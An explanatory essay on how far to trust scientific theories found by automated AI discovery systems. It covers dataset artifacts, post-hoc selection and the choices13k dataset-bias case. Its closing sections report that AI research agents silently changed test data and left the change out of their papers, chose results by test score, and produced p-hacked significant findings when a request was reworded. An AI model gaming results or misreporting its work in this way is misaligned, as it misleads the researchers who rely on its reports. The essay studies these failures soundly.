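# Trusting scientific theories found by automated AI research systems

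## What discovery systems produce and how a well-fitting theory can be wrong

Automated scientific discovery is the use of computer programs to find scientific theories, not only to calculate the consequences of existing ones. Such programs have existed for decades. The newer ones rely on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can put a theory into words, turn it into working code, compare the code's output with data, and repeat the process a few hundred times. A *discovery system* is any AI system that proposes theories and scores them against data, whether or not it runs its own experiments.

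A *theory* is a mechanism proposed to explain a class of phenomena and stated precisely enough to predict new observations. Good predictions alone do not make something a theory. A harbour master with a century of tide tables can predict high water very well without knowing anything about the Moon. Newton's account of the tides also predicts high water, but it can be applied to a planet with two moons, where the tables are useless.

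A theory can predict well and still get the mechanism wrong, as in this invented case. Suppose researchers recruit 400 people online for a flat fee and have them study a list of 60 words. The participants then see 120 words, half of them new, and judge each one old or new. Guessing would give 50% correct. Participants get 90% right in the first quarter of the test but only 60% in the last. A discovery system proposes an *interference theory*, in which every test word leaves its own memory trace and the accumulating traces blur the memory of the original list. The theory includes an equation that fits the data.

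But accuracy could also fall without anyone's memory getting worse, if a growing share of the participants stopped reading and pressed keys at random. If attentive people score 90% throughout and inattentive people 50%, average accuracy is 0.9 − 0.4*s*, where *s* is the share who have given up. Shares of 0, 25, 50 and 75% over the four quarters give 90, 80, 70 and 60% correct. The interference theory would fit these scores well even though inattention caused the decline, and an examiner would be wrong to use it to decide how long a test should be.

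### Three kinds of discovery system

The simplest systems fit models to one fixed dataset. Some train a neural network, which may predict well but remain opaque. Others use symbolic regression, which searches possible formulas for a short one that fits the data. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) survey these methods in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. They object that the standard ones include no formal reasoning, so a formula can fit the data but have no grounding in established theory.

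Other systems have a language model write each theory as a short program. DisCo, which Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, presented in November, works this way on existing psychological data. One of its three datasets comes from a memory experiment much like the invented one: 1,358 people each judged about a hundred words as old or new. The language model writes a program that predicts each answer, the system fits and scores it, and the best programs go back into the prompt as examples for the next attempt. After 200 candidates the run ends. On the memory data the best set of runs reached an average score of 51.95, against 61.81 for the textbook model. (The score is the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for each adjustable parameter. Lower is better.)

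In *closed-loop discovery*, the system also designs experiments, collects the data and revises its theories, repeatedly. Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, built such a system, AUTO-PSYCH, and gave it access to a website where researchers recruit paid participants. It picks the questions that best distinguish its current theories, posts the experiment and retrieves the answers. One AI agent then looks for where the best theory predicts poorly, and another writes new theories to fix those errors. In one series, 359 people judged which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random. All three runs ended with a theory that predicted these judgments better than four theories from the literature. The best had 17 parameters for the group and six more for each participant, while no theory from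 the literature had more than seven in total.

A finding in molecular biology that the AI company Anthropic reported on 23 September 2026 falls somewhere between these kinds. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), its model Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), citing the company's preprint, reports that 949 agent sessions worked for 21.5 hours on a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters, scored 3,564 candidate families and filed 19 reports for people to review. One report described an enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria. The gene lies beside a long run of evenly spaced DNA repeats, a layout like that of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's scientists then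 did the laboratory work and found that the repeats give rise to a set of distinct short RNAs.

So far this is an observation, not a theory. Nobody has shown that the enzyme is active or knows what the system does for the virus. A theory would explain what the short RNAs are for and predict what happens when they are deleted. Credit for the finding is also disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a Copenhagen biologist told reporters the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) includes the company's reply that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts. The dispute is no reason to doubt the repeats, and if another team saw them earlier, that is some reason to believe they are real.

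### Why a proof checker cannot settle the matter

Mathematicians can verify a result in a way that experimenters cannot. They can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms. If the check succeeds, the theorem holds, regardless of who found the proof or how many failed attempts came before it. Someone must still make sure that the formal statement matches the intended question, and Cornelio and colleagues warn that errors can enter at this step.

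They argue that natural science cannot adopt the whole method because it has no agreed axioms, and even quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other. Psychology has still less to start from. Prystawski and colleagues concede that nobody can measure how far a discovered theory is from the true model of human cognition, because nobody knows the true model. Checking is also more expensive. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that a computer can verify a candidate in mathematics at negligible cost, while every test in biomedicine is slow and expensive and gives only part of an answer.

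More data of the same kind will not fill the gap, because a finite set of observations always agrees with more than one mechanism. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of how common this is in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. They studied puzzles in which a person sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the hidden rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. For thousands of wrong answers, they searched for short programs that would produce exactly the same answer. They succeeded for about half, with a median of two different programs per answer. In 1.7% of the cases they could model, the program also reproduced every example the person had been shown, so anyone who followed that rule had a theory that fit all the available evidence and still gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

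### Held-out tests, transfer tests and mean squared error

To guard against theories that fit well but are wrong, researchers usually keep some data back. *Training data* are the observations a system uses to build and adjust its theories. In a *held-out test*, researchers score a theory on data they set aside from the same dataset. Kwon and colleagues, for instance, kept a fifth of the participants in each dataset out of the search and computed the final scores on their data. In a *transfer test*, researchers score the theory on data from another source, with other subjects or under other conditions.

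Both tests need a measure of how far off a theory is. A common one is the *mean squared error* (MSE), the average squared gap between prediction and observation:

MSE = (1/*n*) × Σ (predicted − observed)²

Suppose the researchers in the invented memory experiment set aside 80 of the 400 online participants, and a colleague later repeats the experiment in a laboratory with a supervisor in the room. The comparison is a deliberately simple rival theory that people always get 75% right.

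| Quarter of the test | Observed, held-out online participants | Observed, laboratory participants | Predicted, interference theory | Predicted, dull rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Fourth | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

On the held-out participants, the interference theory's predictions are off by 0, 0.02, 0 and 0.02. The squared errors add up to 0.0008, and dividing by four gives an MSE of 0.0002. The dull rival has an MSE of 0.0125, more than sixty times as large. In the laboratory, the interference theory's predictions are off by 0, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.26, for an MSE of 0.0286. The dull rival, which amounts to having no theory, does better there, with an MSE of 0.0197.

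The held-out test worked properly, but the 80 people it used came from the same website, were paid the same flat fee, and got bored at the same rate. A held-out test shows whether a theory carries over to more data of the same kind, not whether the theory is true.

An MSE also depends on what one averages before computing it. The interference theory and the boredom theory predict the same average accuracy for the group, so no MSE on group averages can separate them. For individuals, the interference theory predicts that each person will decline gradually, while the boredom theory predicts that some people will drop abruptly to guessing and the rest will stay at 90%. Even the true theory will not reach an MSE of zero on noisy data, so a single MSE means very little without a rival theory's MSE to compare it with.

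### Where the error comes from

The boredom in the invented experiment is a *dataset artifact*, a regularity that comes from how researchers collected or selected the data and not from the phenomenon under study. A related problem is *dataset bias*, a systematic difference between datasets on the same subject that makes models trained on one predict another badly. Both can occur even when researchers are careful. In a real case, a theory of risky choice found on choices13k, a large dataset of decisions between gambles, turned out to be partly a description of that dataset. Closed-loop systems can also create artifacts. In AUTO-PSYCH's coin-flip experiments, a template error left the order of the questions unrandomised, and participants saw them in order of how informative the system predicted they would be. Any drift in attention over the session would therefore coincide with changes in question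 type. Prystawski and colleagues disclose the error themselves. It does not show that the winning theory is wrong, but it leaves drifting attention as a possible alternative explanation, which randomisation would have ruled out.

A theory can also fit well because the search that found it covered many candidates. Suppose a system tries 200 worthless theories, and each has a 1% chance of passing some test by luck. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real candidates are variations on one another, so their chances are not independent and the probability will usually be lower, but trying more theories still makes a lucky pass more likely. Trying many analyses or models and reporting the one whose results look best is called *post-hoc selection*. Although failed attempts at a proof don't count against a valid one, a large number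 of failed theories is a reason to trust the survivor's score less.

A held-out test protects against this kind of luck if researchers use it only once, after making their final choice. If they use the held-out score to choose again, the held-out data effectively become training data. New data give even better protection. AUTO-PSYCH could write up to 90 theories in a single run. Its makers collected data from 1,108 participants to test the winning theories from three runs on a language task. Two of the winners clearly beat the best of the theories their runs had started from, but the third did not.

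Search can also fail in a cruder way, by producing a program that scores well because it uses information it shouldn't have, even if no one intended this. Kwon and colleagues describe models that fit well because they use outcomes from later in the experiment, which the participant could not have known at the time. In the memory example, a program that used a person's later mistakes to "predict" the earlier ones would fit well without explaining anything.

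The last source of error is the language model that supplied the ideas, or the simulator that supplied the data. Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an automated science of the mind*, warn that a search guided by a language model inherits biases from the model's training text. Interference is a standard idea in the literature on memory, so a language model will readily propose it. The model is less likely to propose that participants stopped reading, because hardly anyone publishes that as a theory of memory. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, acknowledge this bias towards canonical theories in their own closed-loop system, AutoCog. So if five runs of one language model arrive at the same theory, they don't provide five independent pieces of evidence for it.

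The starting model also affects the result. On the memory data, DisCo did worse when it started from the textbook model (an average of 56.03) than from a null model (51.95). On a planning task, starting from the null model was worse by about 19 points. If the data alone had guided the search, both starting points would have led to similar results.

Simulators can inherit the same problem from their training data. Some researchers replace human participants with a model trained on records of human behaviour, at least for early tests. Jagadish and colleagues caution that such a model may rely on shortcuts, or drift towards an average person who does not exist, and they fear "persuasive-looking results that are scientifically hollow". Suppose a researcher tests the interference theory on a simulator trained on earlier online studies. The training data include the bored participants, so the simulated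 accuracy will also fall over the session, and the test will seem to confirm the theory.

### The order of the checks

After the choices13k case has shown the problem, it makes sense to take the checks roughly in order of how much they require. An audit of how the system found the theory needs only the search records: how many candidates there were, what data the winner used, and who chose it and when. A *recovery test*, which uses data from a mechanism known to the testers, needs little more than computing time. It belongs before the transfer test, which needs a second dataset, because when a theory fails on new data it helps to know whether the system can find a right theory at all. *Preregistration*, a public and dated commitment to hypotheses and analysis, needs data that do not exist yet. An *adversarial collaboration* needs the most, since holders of rival theories must agree in advance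 on a test that could count against either. AutoCog went through several of these checks, so it shows how they work in combination. Research by AI systems on how to make AI systems behave as intended comes after that, because there the language model's habits are both a possible source of error and what is being studied.

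## A theory of risky choice that partly described its dataset

Psychologists and economists often study how people handle risk by asking them to choose between gambles. *SimBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well language models simulate people, reprints a typical problem from the choices13k dataset. Machine A pays $26 with 95% probability and otherwise costs the player $1. Machine B pays $21 with 95% probability and otherwise pays $23. A pays more on average ($24.65 against $21.10), but only A can lose the player money. A theory of risky choice predicts what share of people will pick each of any two such gambles, given their payoffs and probabilities.

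*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) introduced choices13k because earlier datasets were too small for machine learning. The researchers generated 13,006 problems at random and gave them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker answered 20 problems for $0.75 plus a tenth of the winnings from one of them, and about 16 people answered each problem. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) used 9,831 of these problems to search for a better theory. The search was less automated than DisCo's or AUTO-PSYCH's because people decided which kinds of theory to consider. Neural networks then found the best theory of each kind.

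### From expected utility to a mixture of theories

The kinds of theory form a ladder, and each rung drops an assumption of the rung below. At the bottom is expected value, the average payoff. If gamble A pays *xᵢ* with probability *pᵢ*, its value is

V(A) = Σ *xᵢ* *pᵢ*

Expected utility theory replaces each payoff with its subjective worth *u*(*xᵢ*), since a second $50 may please a person less than the first:

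V(A) = Σ *u*(*xᵢ*) *pᵢ*

Theorists usually choose a formula for *u* by hand. Peterson and colleagues instead had a neural network learn the curve that best predicted people's choices. The probability of choosing A rises with V(A), and another parameter describes how consistently people choose the option with the higher value. The theory correctly predicted the majority's choice on 81.41% of problems outside the training data.

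Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, adds that people also distort probabilities:

V(A) = Σ *u*(*xᵢ*) π(*pᵢ*)

When the network learned both curves, accuracy rose to 82.33%. The learned π gave too much weight to unlikely outcomes, as in the original theory, but the excess was much smaller than usual in applications of the theory.

The next rung allows any function of a gamble's payoffs and probabilities, as long as the value of A does not depend on what B offers. This step improved predictions more than the step from expected utility to prospect theory had. The top rung, a *context-dependent* network, drops that condition too. It takes both gambles as input and outputs the probability of choosing A, with no psychological constraints. Its accuracy was 84.81%, and the step up to it improved predictions more than any other on the ladder.

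But the winning network was opaque. To get an explanation out of it, Peterson and colleagues looked for the types of problem on which the classic theories fell furthest behind. These were pairs in which one gamble is plainly better than the other, and pairs that set likely losses against high uncertainty. They then built a *mixture of theories* with two utility curves, one of which counts losses more heavily than gains, and two probability curves, one of which exaggerates small probabilities. Two further networks take both gambles as input and determine how much each curve contributes. Where one gamble is plainly better, the model instead predicts a single fixed rate learned from the data. The mixture was something a psychologist could interpret, and it reached 84.15%, almost as good as the opaque network.

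The review *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* (2022) presented the mixture as a newly discovered theory that was likely to drive future studies. A commentary in *Science* suggested that researchers could now outsource theory generation to machine-learning algorithms. Peterson and colleagues were more careful, writing that it would still take human ingenuity to turn their description of people's choices into an account of the mental process. But they concluded that theories of choice will have to become more complex, because their flexible models did worse than human theories with small amounts of data and better with large amounts.

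### Training on one dataset and testing on another

In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024), Thomas, Straub and colleagues checked whether models that do well on held-out choices13k problems also predict choices in other datasets. They needed no new experiment because all the data were public. The study grew out of a course project, according to *Dataset bias in machine learned theories of economic decisions* (2024), a statement from TU Darmstadt, the German university where the researchers worked. Bourgin and Peterson helped them rebuild the original models.

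The other dataset was CPC15, from a 2015 competition to predict risky choices. For it, 446 students at two Israeli universities chose between gambles in a laboratory. Each student made 750 decisions, and they earned 45 shekels on average. Bourgin and colleagues had based choices13k on this competition, so the two datasets describe gambles in the same format.

CPC15 contains only 150 different problems, which is too few to train a neural network from scratch. Bourgin and colleagues had therefore first trained a network on BEAST's predictions for about 100,000 invented problems. BEAST is a psychological model that combines a gamble's expected value with several kinds of mental simulation. This first stage makes the network a rough copy of BEAST, and further training on real choices then corrects it. Thomas and colleagues trained a network on CPC15 in this way, and others on choices13k with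 and without the BEAST stage. The table gives mean squared errors on test problems, multiplied by 100.

| Training data | Error on CPC15 (laboratory) | Error on choices13k (online) |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST, then CPC15 | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| BEAST, then choices13k | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| choices13k only | 1.94 | 1.30 |

An error of 0.53 corresponds to a typical miss of about 7 percentage points in the share of people who choose a gamble, and an error of 2.77 to a miss of about 17 points.

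The fair comparison, however, is down a column, where the test data are the same, rather than across the first row. About 16 people answered each problem in choices13k, against roughly 90 in CPC15, and a share estimated from 16 people is less precise. Suppose that 80% of all people would choose A, and that each person always makes the same choice. In samples of 16, the observed share will typically miss 80% by about 10 points, which adds 1.0 to the error of even a perfect theory. In samples of 90, sampling error adds less than 0.2.

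The gap is still there. On the laboratory data, the network trained on choices13k after the BEAST stage has an error of 1.38, against 0.53 for the network trained on CPC15. On the online data, the errors are 1.00 and 2.77. Thomas and colleagues found the same pattern with simpler methods. Overfitting is an unlikely cause, because the choices13k networks did well on choices13k problems they had not seen. They also had almost ninety times as many problems to learn from, so one would have expected them to do well on CPC15 too. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the participants in the two datasets had behaved differently, a case of dataset bias.

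### Stochastic dominance

A transfer test can show that two datasets differ, but not how. Few problems appear in both datasets, so Thomas and colleagues could not compare people's answers directly. Instead, they had a CPC15 network and a choices13k network predict the same problems and looked for features of the problems that were associated with a large gap between the two predictions. The raw payoffs and probabilities explained only 12% of the variance in the gap. Adding simple comparisons of the two gambles, such as the difference in expected value, raised this to 49%, and adding features from the psychological literature raised it to 58%. The most informative features all described how much better one gamble was than the other.

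The clearest such feature is *stochastic dominance*. Gamble A stochastically dominates gamble B if A is at least as likely as B to pay any given amount or more, and is more likely to do so for at least one amount. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, A pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. B pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85.

| Chance of winning at least | Gamble A | Gamble B |
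|---|---|---|
| $12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $14 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| $90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| $96 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose A. This is not obvious at a glance, because B's $90 looks much better than A's $14 and the expected values differ by only 40 cents.

In the laboratory, most people got such problems right. For 95% of the dominated problems in CPC15, the better gamble's share of choices was between 0.84 and 1.00. In choices13k, the range was 0.62 to 0.97. Small samples would widen the range but would not lower its upper end. The choices13k network learned this pattern and made no extreme predictions.

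The mixture of theories has the same pattern built in. For dominated problems, which make up 16% of choices13k, it predicts one fixed rate of choosing the worse gamble. This rate estimates how often Mechanical Turk workers chose it, and the students in CPC15 did so less often. A reader could not tell from the theory that the rate depends on where the participants came from.

### Why an automatic explanation missed the cause

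Thomas and colleagues also tried to find the cause automatically with SHAP, a popular method for explaining the output of neural networks. For each prediction, SHAP gives every input a number for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. They applied SHAP to the gap between the two networks and found that six basic inputs contributed most: the high payoff, its probability and the low payoff of each gamble.

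That is true but not helpful. Each of the networks' inputs is a single number describing the gambles, while dominance is a relation among all the payoffs and probabilities, so SHAP can't give dominance its own score. Thomas and colleagues then tried to reconstruct dominance and similar psychological features from the SHAP numbers with a linear regression, which recovered between 14% and 54% of the variance in those features. A nonlinear method might have done better. They found the cause because dominance was already a standard concept in economics and they knew to look for it.

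A language model would also have been trained on text about the concept, but it might not attribute the choices to participants who weren't paying attention. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) lists the mechanisms in such models' explanations of choices from choices13k. Equiprobability bias, the tendency to treat all outcomes as equally likely, came up in 41 problems and optimism bias in 37. Both could lead an attentive person to misjudge a gamble, but someone who wasn't reading the problems would make some of the same choices.

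### The decision-noise model

In every comparison, the online choices were closer to an even split than the laboratory choices, possibly because online participants chose more randomly. To test this, Thomas and colleagues added noise to the CPC15 network's predictions in two steps.

The first step makes everyone less consistent. It converts the predicted share *p* into log-odds, multiplies them by a factor *f* smaller than 1, and converts the result back into a share *p₁*:

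ln(*p₁* / (1 − *p₁*)) = *f* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The second step assumes that a proportion *g* of the participants simply guess:

final prediction = (1 − *g*) × *p₁* + *g* × 0.5

Thomas and colleagues estimated both numbers from the choices13k training data and got *f* = 0.6236 and *g* = 0.2757. Suppose the CPC15 network predicts that 95% of people will choose gamble A. The odds are 19 to 1, and the log-odds are 2.944. Multiplying by 0.6236 gives 1.836, which corresponds to a share of 0.863. Then 0.7243 × 0.863 + 0.2757 × 0.5 = 0.763, so the model predicts that about 76% of online participants will choose A. A prediction of 70% becomes 59%, and a prediction of 100% becomes 86%.

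Applying the same arithmetic to the laboratory's range for dominated problems, 0.84 to 1.00, gives 0.67 to 0.86. The observed range in choices13k was wider, 0.62 to 0.97, but the two are roughly compatible because samples of 16 people spread the observed shares in both directions.

Adding the noise reduced the CPC15 network's error on the choices13k training data from 2.69 to 1.49. The error fell about as much on the test data, from 2.77 to 1.53, which is better evidence because *f* and *g* came from the training data. Thomas and colleagues say the noise closes more than half of the gap between the networks. On the test data, it closes 84% of the gap to the network trained only on choices13k, and 70% of the gap to the better one with the BEAST stage. On CPC15 itself, the noise raised the error from 0.53 to 1.43, as one would expect if the students chose more carefully.

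This is good evidence that choices13k is noisier, but weaker evidence about why. The analysis used only the share of choices that went to each gamble, and many mixtures of careful and careless people produce the same shares, so the 27.57% can't be read as the proportion of people who guessed. Bourgin and colleagues had excluded participants who chose the same side of the screen in more than 80% of trials, but a person who clicks at random usually passes that filter. Lower pay and less practice could also have made the online participants' choices less decisive. They saw each problem for two blocks of five trials, while the students had five blocks. Thomas and colleagues write that a record of each individual's decisions, in order, would allow a closer analysis.

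### What can be said for the original theory

Neither step of the noise model moves a prediction across 0.5. If most people would choose a gamble in the laboratory, the model predicts that most people will choose it online too, but by a smaller margin. So if noise were the only difference between the datasets, a theory that predicts the majority's choice well online should also do so in the laboratory, even though its predicted shares would be wrong. The accuracies of 81.41% to 84.81% are therefore less affected by this problem than the mean squared errors that Thomas and colleagues compared.

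Guessing could, however, have affected the squared errors. When one gamble is far better than the other, a theory of the expected-utility type predicts that close to 100% of participants will choose it. If more than a quarter of them guess, the true share can't rise above about 86%. A flexible network can learn this ceiling, and a fixed rate for dominated gambles captures it where it has the most effect. Some of the flexible models' lead could have come from this, which would weaken the argument that theories of choice must become more complex. Refitting every model in the comparison with a guessing rate added would show how much of the lead was due to guessing.

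Peterson and colleagues also went beyond a held-out test by collecting choices on 1,000 new problems from a new group of participants. They replicated their core findings, with similar results for individual participants. According to Thomas and colleagues, the new group came from Prolific, a different recruitment website. The ranking of theories is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one sample or one website. But Prolific participants may be distracted in the same ways as Mechanical Turk participants, so the replication does little to rule out a difference between online and laboratory participants.

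Thomas and colleagues ran the transfer test on networks, not on the mixture of theories itself. They leave open whether the findings of Peterson and colleagues carry over to the laboratory and whether more constrained models would carry over better. Their test was also somewhat unfair to the context-dependent network from the 2021 study. Peterson and colleagues had left out problems with hidden probabilities or without feedback, because this network has no input for either. Thomas and colleagues put them back in to compare all models on the same set, so the network's error of 2.01 on CPC15 probably overstates how badly it transfers. The networks in the table above do have inputs for hidden probabilities and feedback and still transferred badly, so the dataset bias is real.

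It is unclear whether the laboratory is the better standard. Thomas and colleagues cite one study in which laboratory participants often failed to follow instructions, and another in which Mechanical Turk workers did better than laboratory participants on an attention check. They also cite a meta-analysis that is very critical of Mechanical Turk data. The laboratory participants in CPC15 were students at two universities in one country, so they don't represent people in general. A company that wants to predict what visitors to its website will click on might be better off with choices13k, including the guessing, while a psychologist who wants to know how people weigh losses against gains would need to remove the guessing as an error.

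*Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* (2022) raises a more general doubt about close fits in this field. People often answer differently when they face the same gamble twice, so a theory that matches their first answers perfectly must miss some of their second answers. This is less of a problem for theories that predict a group's average choice, because averages are more stable than single answers, although averages from 16 people per problem are still not very stable.

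### Later work

Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, three of the five researchers who proposed the 2021 theory, returned to it in 2024, the year Thomas and colleagues published their analysis. In *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, they describe it as a modified prospect theory in which loss aversion and probability weighting depend on context, and which predicts as well as an unconstrained network. They are less optimistic about extracting explanations from networks in general. Suppose a buyer accepts any car that has at least three features from some private list. From a record of past decisions, a computer can quickly find a set of numerical weights that reproduces them all. Finding the list itself is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. So it may be easy to find an accurate predictor but impractical to turn it into an equally accurate theory of the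 desired form.

Keeping more of the old theory may help with transfer. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), including Bourgin, Peterson, Reichman and Griffiths, combined BEAST with a standard machine-learning method. On two large datasets, the hybrid predicted choices more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data. It also generalised well to experimental contexts it had not been trained on. In BEAST, random error already shrinks when one gamble dominates the other, an assumption that matters here. The hybrid's success supports the idea that psychological constraints make a model more portable, though it does not show that the mixture of theories would have passed the same test.

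Newer discovery systems have reused the same data. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), symbolic regression on choices13k rediscovered both expected utility theory and prospect theory. Its version of prospect theory had an accuracy of 82.4%, which the paper describes as higher than the 82.33% from 2021. The difference is about seven of the 9,831 problems, and because the samples were small, the recorded majority choice on some problems will differ from what most people would choose. *OptScientist* (2026) searched for a formula in CPC18, an extended laboratory dataset that contains CPC15. Its makers split individual choices at random into training, validation and test data. The test data include choices by 686 people, nearly all of whom will also have supplied training data because the split was random, so this is a held-out test and not a transfer test.

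## Auditing how the theory was found

Most of the people who supplied OptScientist's test data had also supplied training data. A reader would have to look at how its makers set up the search to learn this, because the formula doesn't show it. An auditor examines the search thoroughly, including the instructions to the system, the candidates it tried, the code it ran and the scores it used to choose a winner.

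### Why the number of attempts matters

Researchers often judge a result by its *p-value*, the probability of a result at least that strong if there is no real effect. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as statistically significant, so a test of an effect that does not exist comes out significant 5% of the time. Someone who runs 20 independent tests of such effects has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one false positive. Readers can allow for this, for instance by dividing the threshold by 20 and requiring a p-value of 0.0025 or less, but only if they know about all 20 tests.

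Coding agents, which write and run their own analysis programs, make it very easy to run many tests. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Kucharski describes giving one of them, Claude Code, a behavioural dataset on 100 people and asking whether it contained any interesting patterns. Within minutes, the agent had checked all the pairwise correlations and group comparisons. It reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities per month, with a p-value of 0.019. If the dataset had ten variables, there would be 45 pairs to test. Even if no two variables were related, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be 1 − 0.981⁴⁵, or about 58%, assuming the tests were independent. Claude Code mentioned that it had looked at every pair; otherwise, the correlation would have looked like the result of a single test.

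Discovery systems usually rank theories by a score rather than a p-value, but the best of 200 scores still overstates how good the theory is. Picking the top score favors theories that did well partly by chance, just as picking the lowest of 200 p-values would.

### Four tests on an invented task

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined how two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, make such choices. Both systems carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. The researchers invented a task for the test because the language models inside these systems may have memorised the answers to existing research problems, and because a system might choose an existing dataset only for its popularity. Each item in the task is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct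 label is "accept" or "reject". The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The system has to develop a method that learns the rule from labelled examples.

Luo and colleagues first tested how the systems choose benchmarks, the datasets on which researchers compare methods. They made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names, shuffled the list for every run and asked the system to choose four. They also listed an earlier method's score on each dataset, which was higher on the easier ones. Agent Laboratory explicitly chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of these it took the first four on the list. A random choice would do that about once in 4,845 runs. This is careless, but it doesn't make the results look better, since the order of the list was random. More worryingly, The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices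 from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it saw the earlier scores, against 18.0% when it did not.

To check whether the systems peeked at test data, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a model that has learned the rule perfectly will then match only 80% or 70% of the labels, so a score well above that ceiling means something is wrong. Each system did 20 runs. Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, with 71.0% against 70%. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it five times, three of them with a score of 100%.

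The code showed that both systems had used only part of the dataset or generated a new one, but neither had peeked. Agent Laboratory's 71.0% came from a subset, which could by luck have contained slightly fewer flipped labels. In another run it generated its own data, logging faster prototyping as the reason. It mentioned neither change in its finished papers, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes omitted such changes too. A reader of those papers could have seen a perfect score with no sign that the test had changed.

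For the third test, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many different colours. They then corrupted the test data so that one measure would come out worse, to see whether the systems would report only the better one. They found no evidence of deliberate misuse. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on which measure the instructions listed first. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even in the ten where it was the worse one. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape measure, which was the better one in those runs, but three runs are too few to support a conclusion. The AI Scientist v2 replaced both measures with others in 16 of its 40 runs.

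### The swapped-score experiment

The fourth test was about post-hoc selection. Both systems try several experiments and use a reward function to choose which one to develop further or report. The reward function should base this choice on training data and on *validation data*, which researchers set aside for comparing candidates so that the test data stay unused until the end. In both systems, however, it also had access to the test scores.

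Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects. In every set, the candidates had the same ranking on training, validation and test data. They then copied each set and reversed the test scores in the copy, so that the best candidate on training and validation data had the worst test score. A reward function that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates from both versions. Each system made 200 choices per version.

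| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, swapped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

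The AI Scientist v2 chose the fifth candidate about half the time, although that candidate had nothing in its favour except its test score. This makes the test score useless as an independent check on the winner. Rejecting a candidate that does well on validation data and badly on test data can be defended, because the candidate may have something wrong with it. The experiment does not show how much choosing by test score inflates the scores in real projects, because it does not show how often test and validation scores disagree when nobody has swapped them.

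### Newer agents

These systems ran on models such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which newer ones have long since surpassed. Newer agents do behave better when the request is blunt. Asher and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents four published political-science datasets that showed little or no effect. According to *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary instructions. When the researchers asked outright for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. But when the researchers presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents complied and worked systematically through alternative analyses. The estimates grew most where the study's design left the most room for choice.

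That study found little *p-hacking*, the practice of searching for an analysis that gives a significant result, unless someone worded the request cleverly. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, found a great deal of it with a request that sounds harmless. They gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time, and the highest rate among the four was 98%. A researcher would have to run about 15 independent tests to get a false positive 54% of the time, and about 41 to get one 88% of the time.

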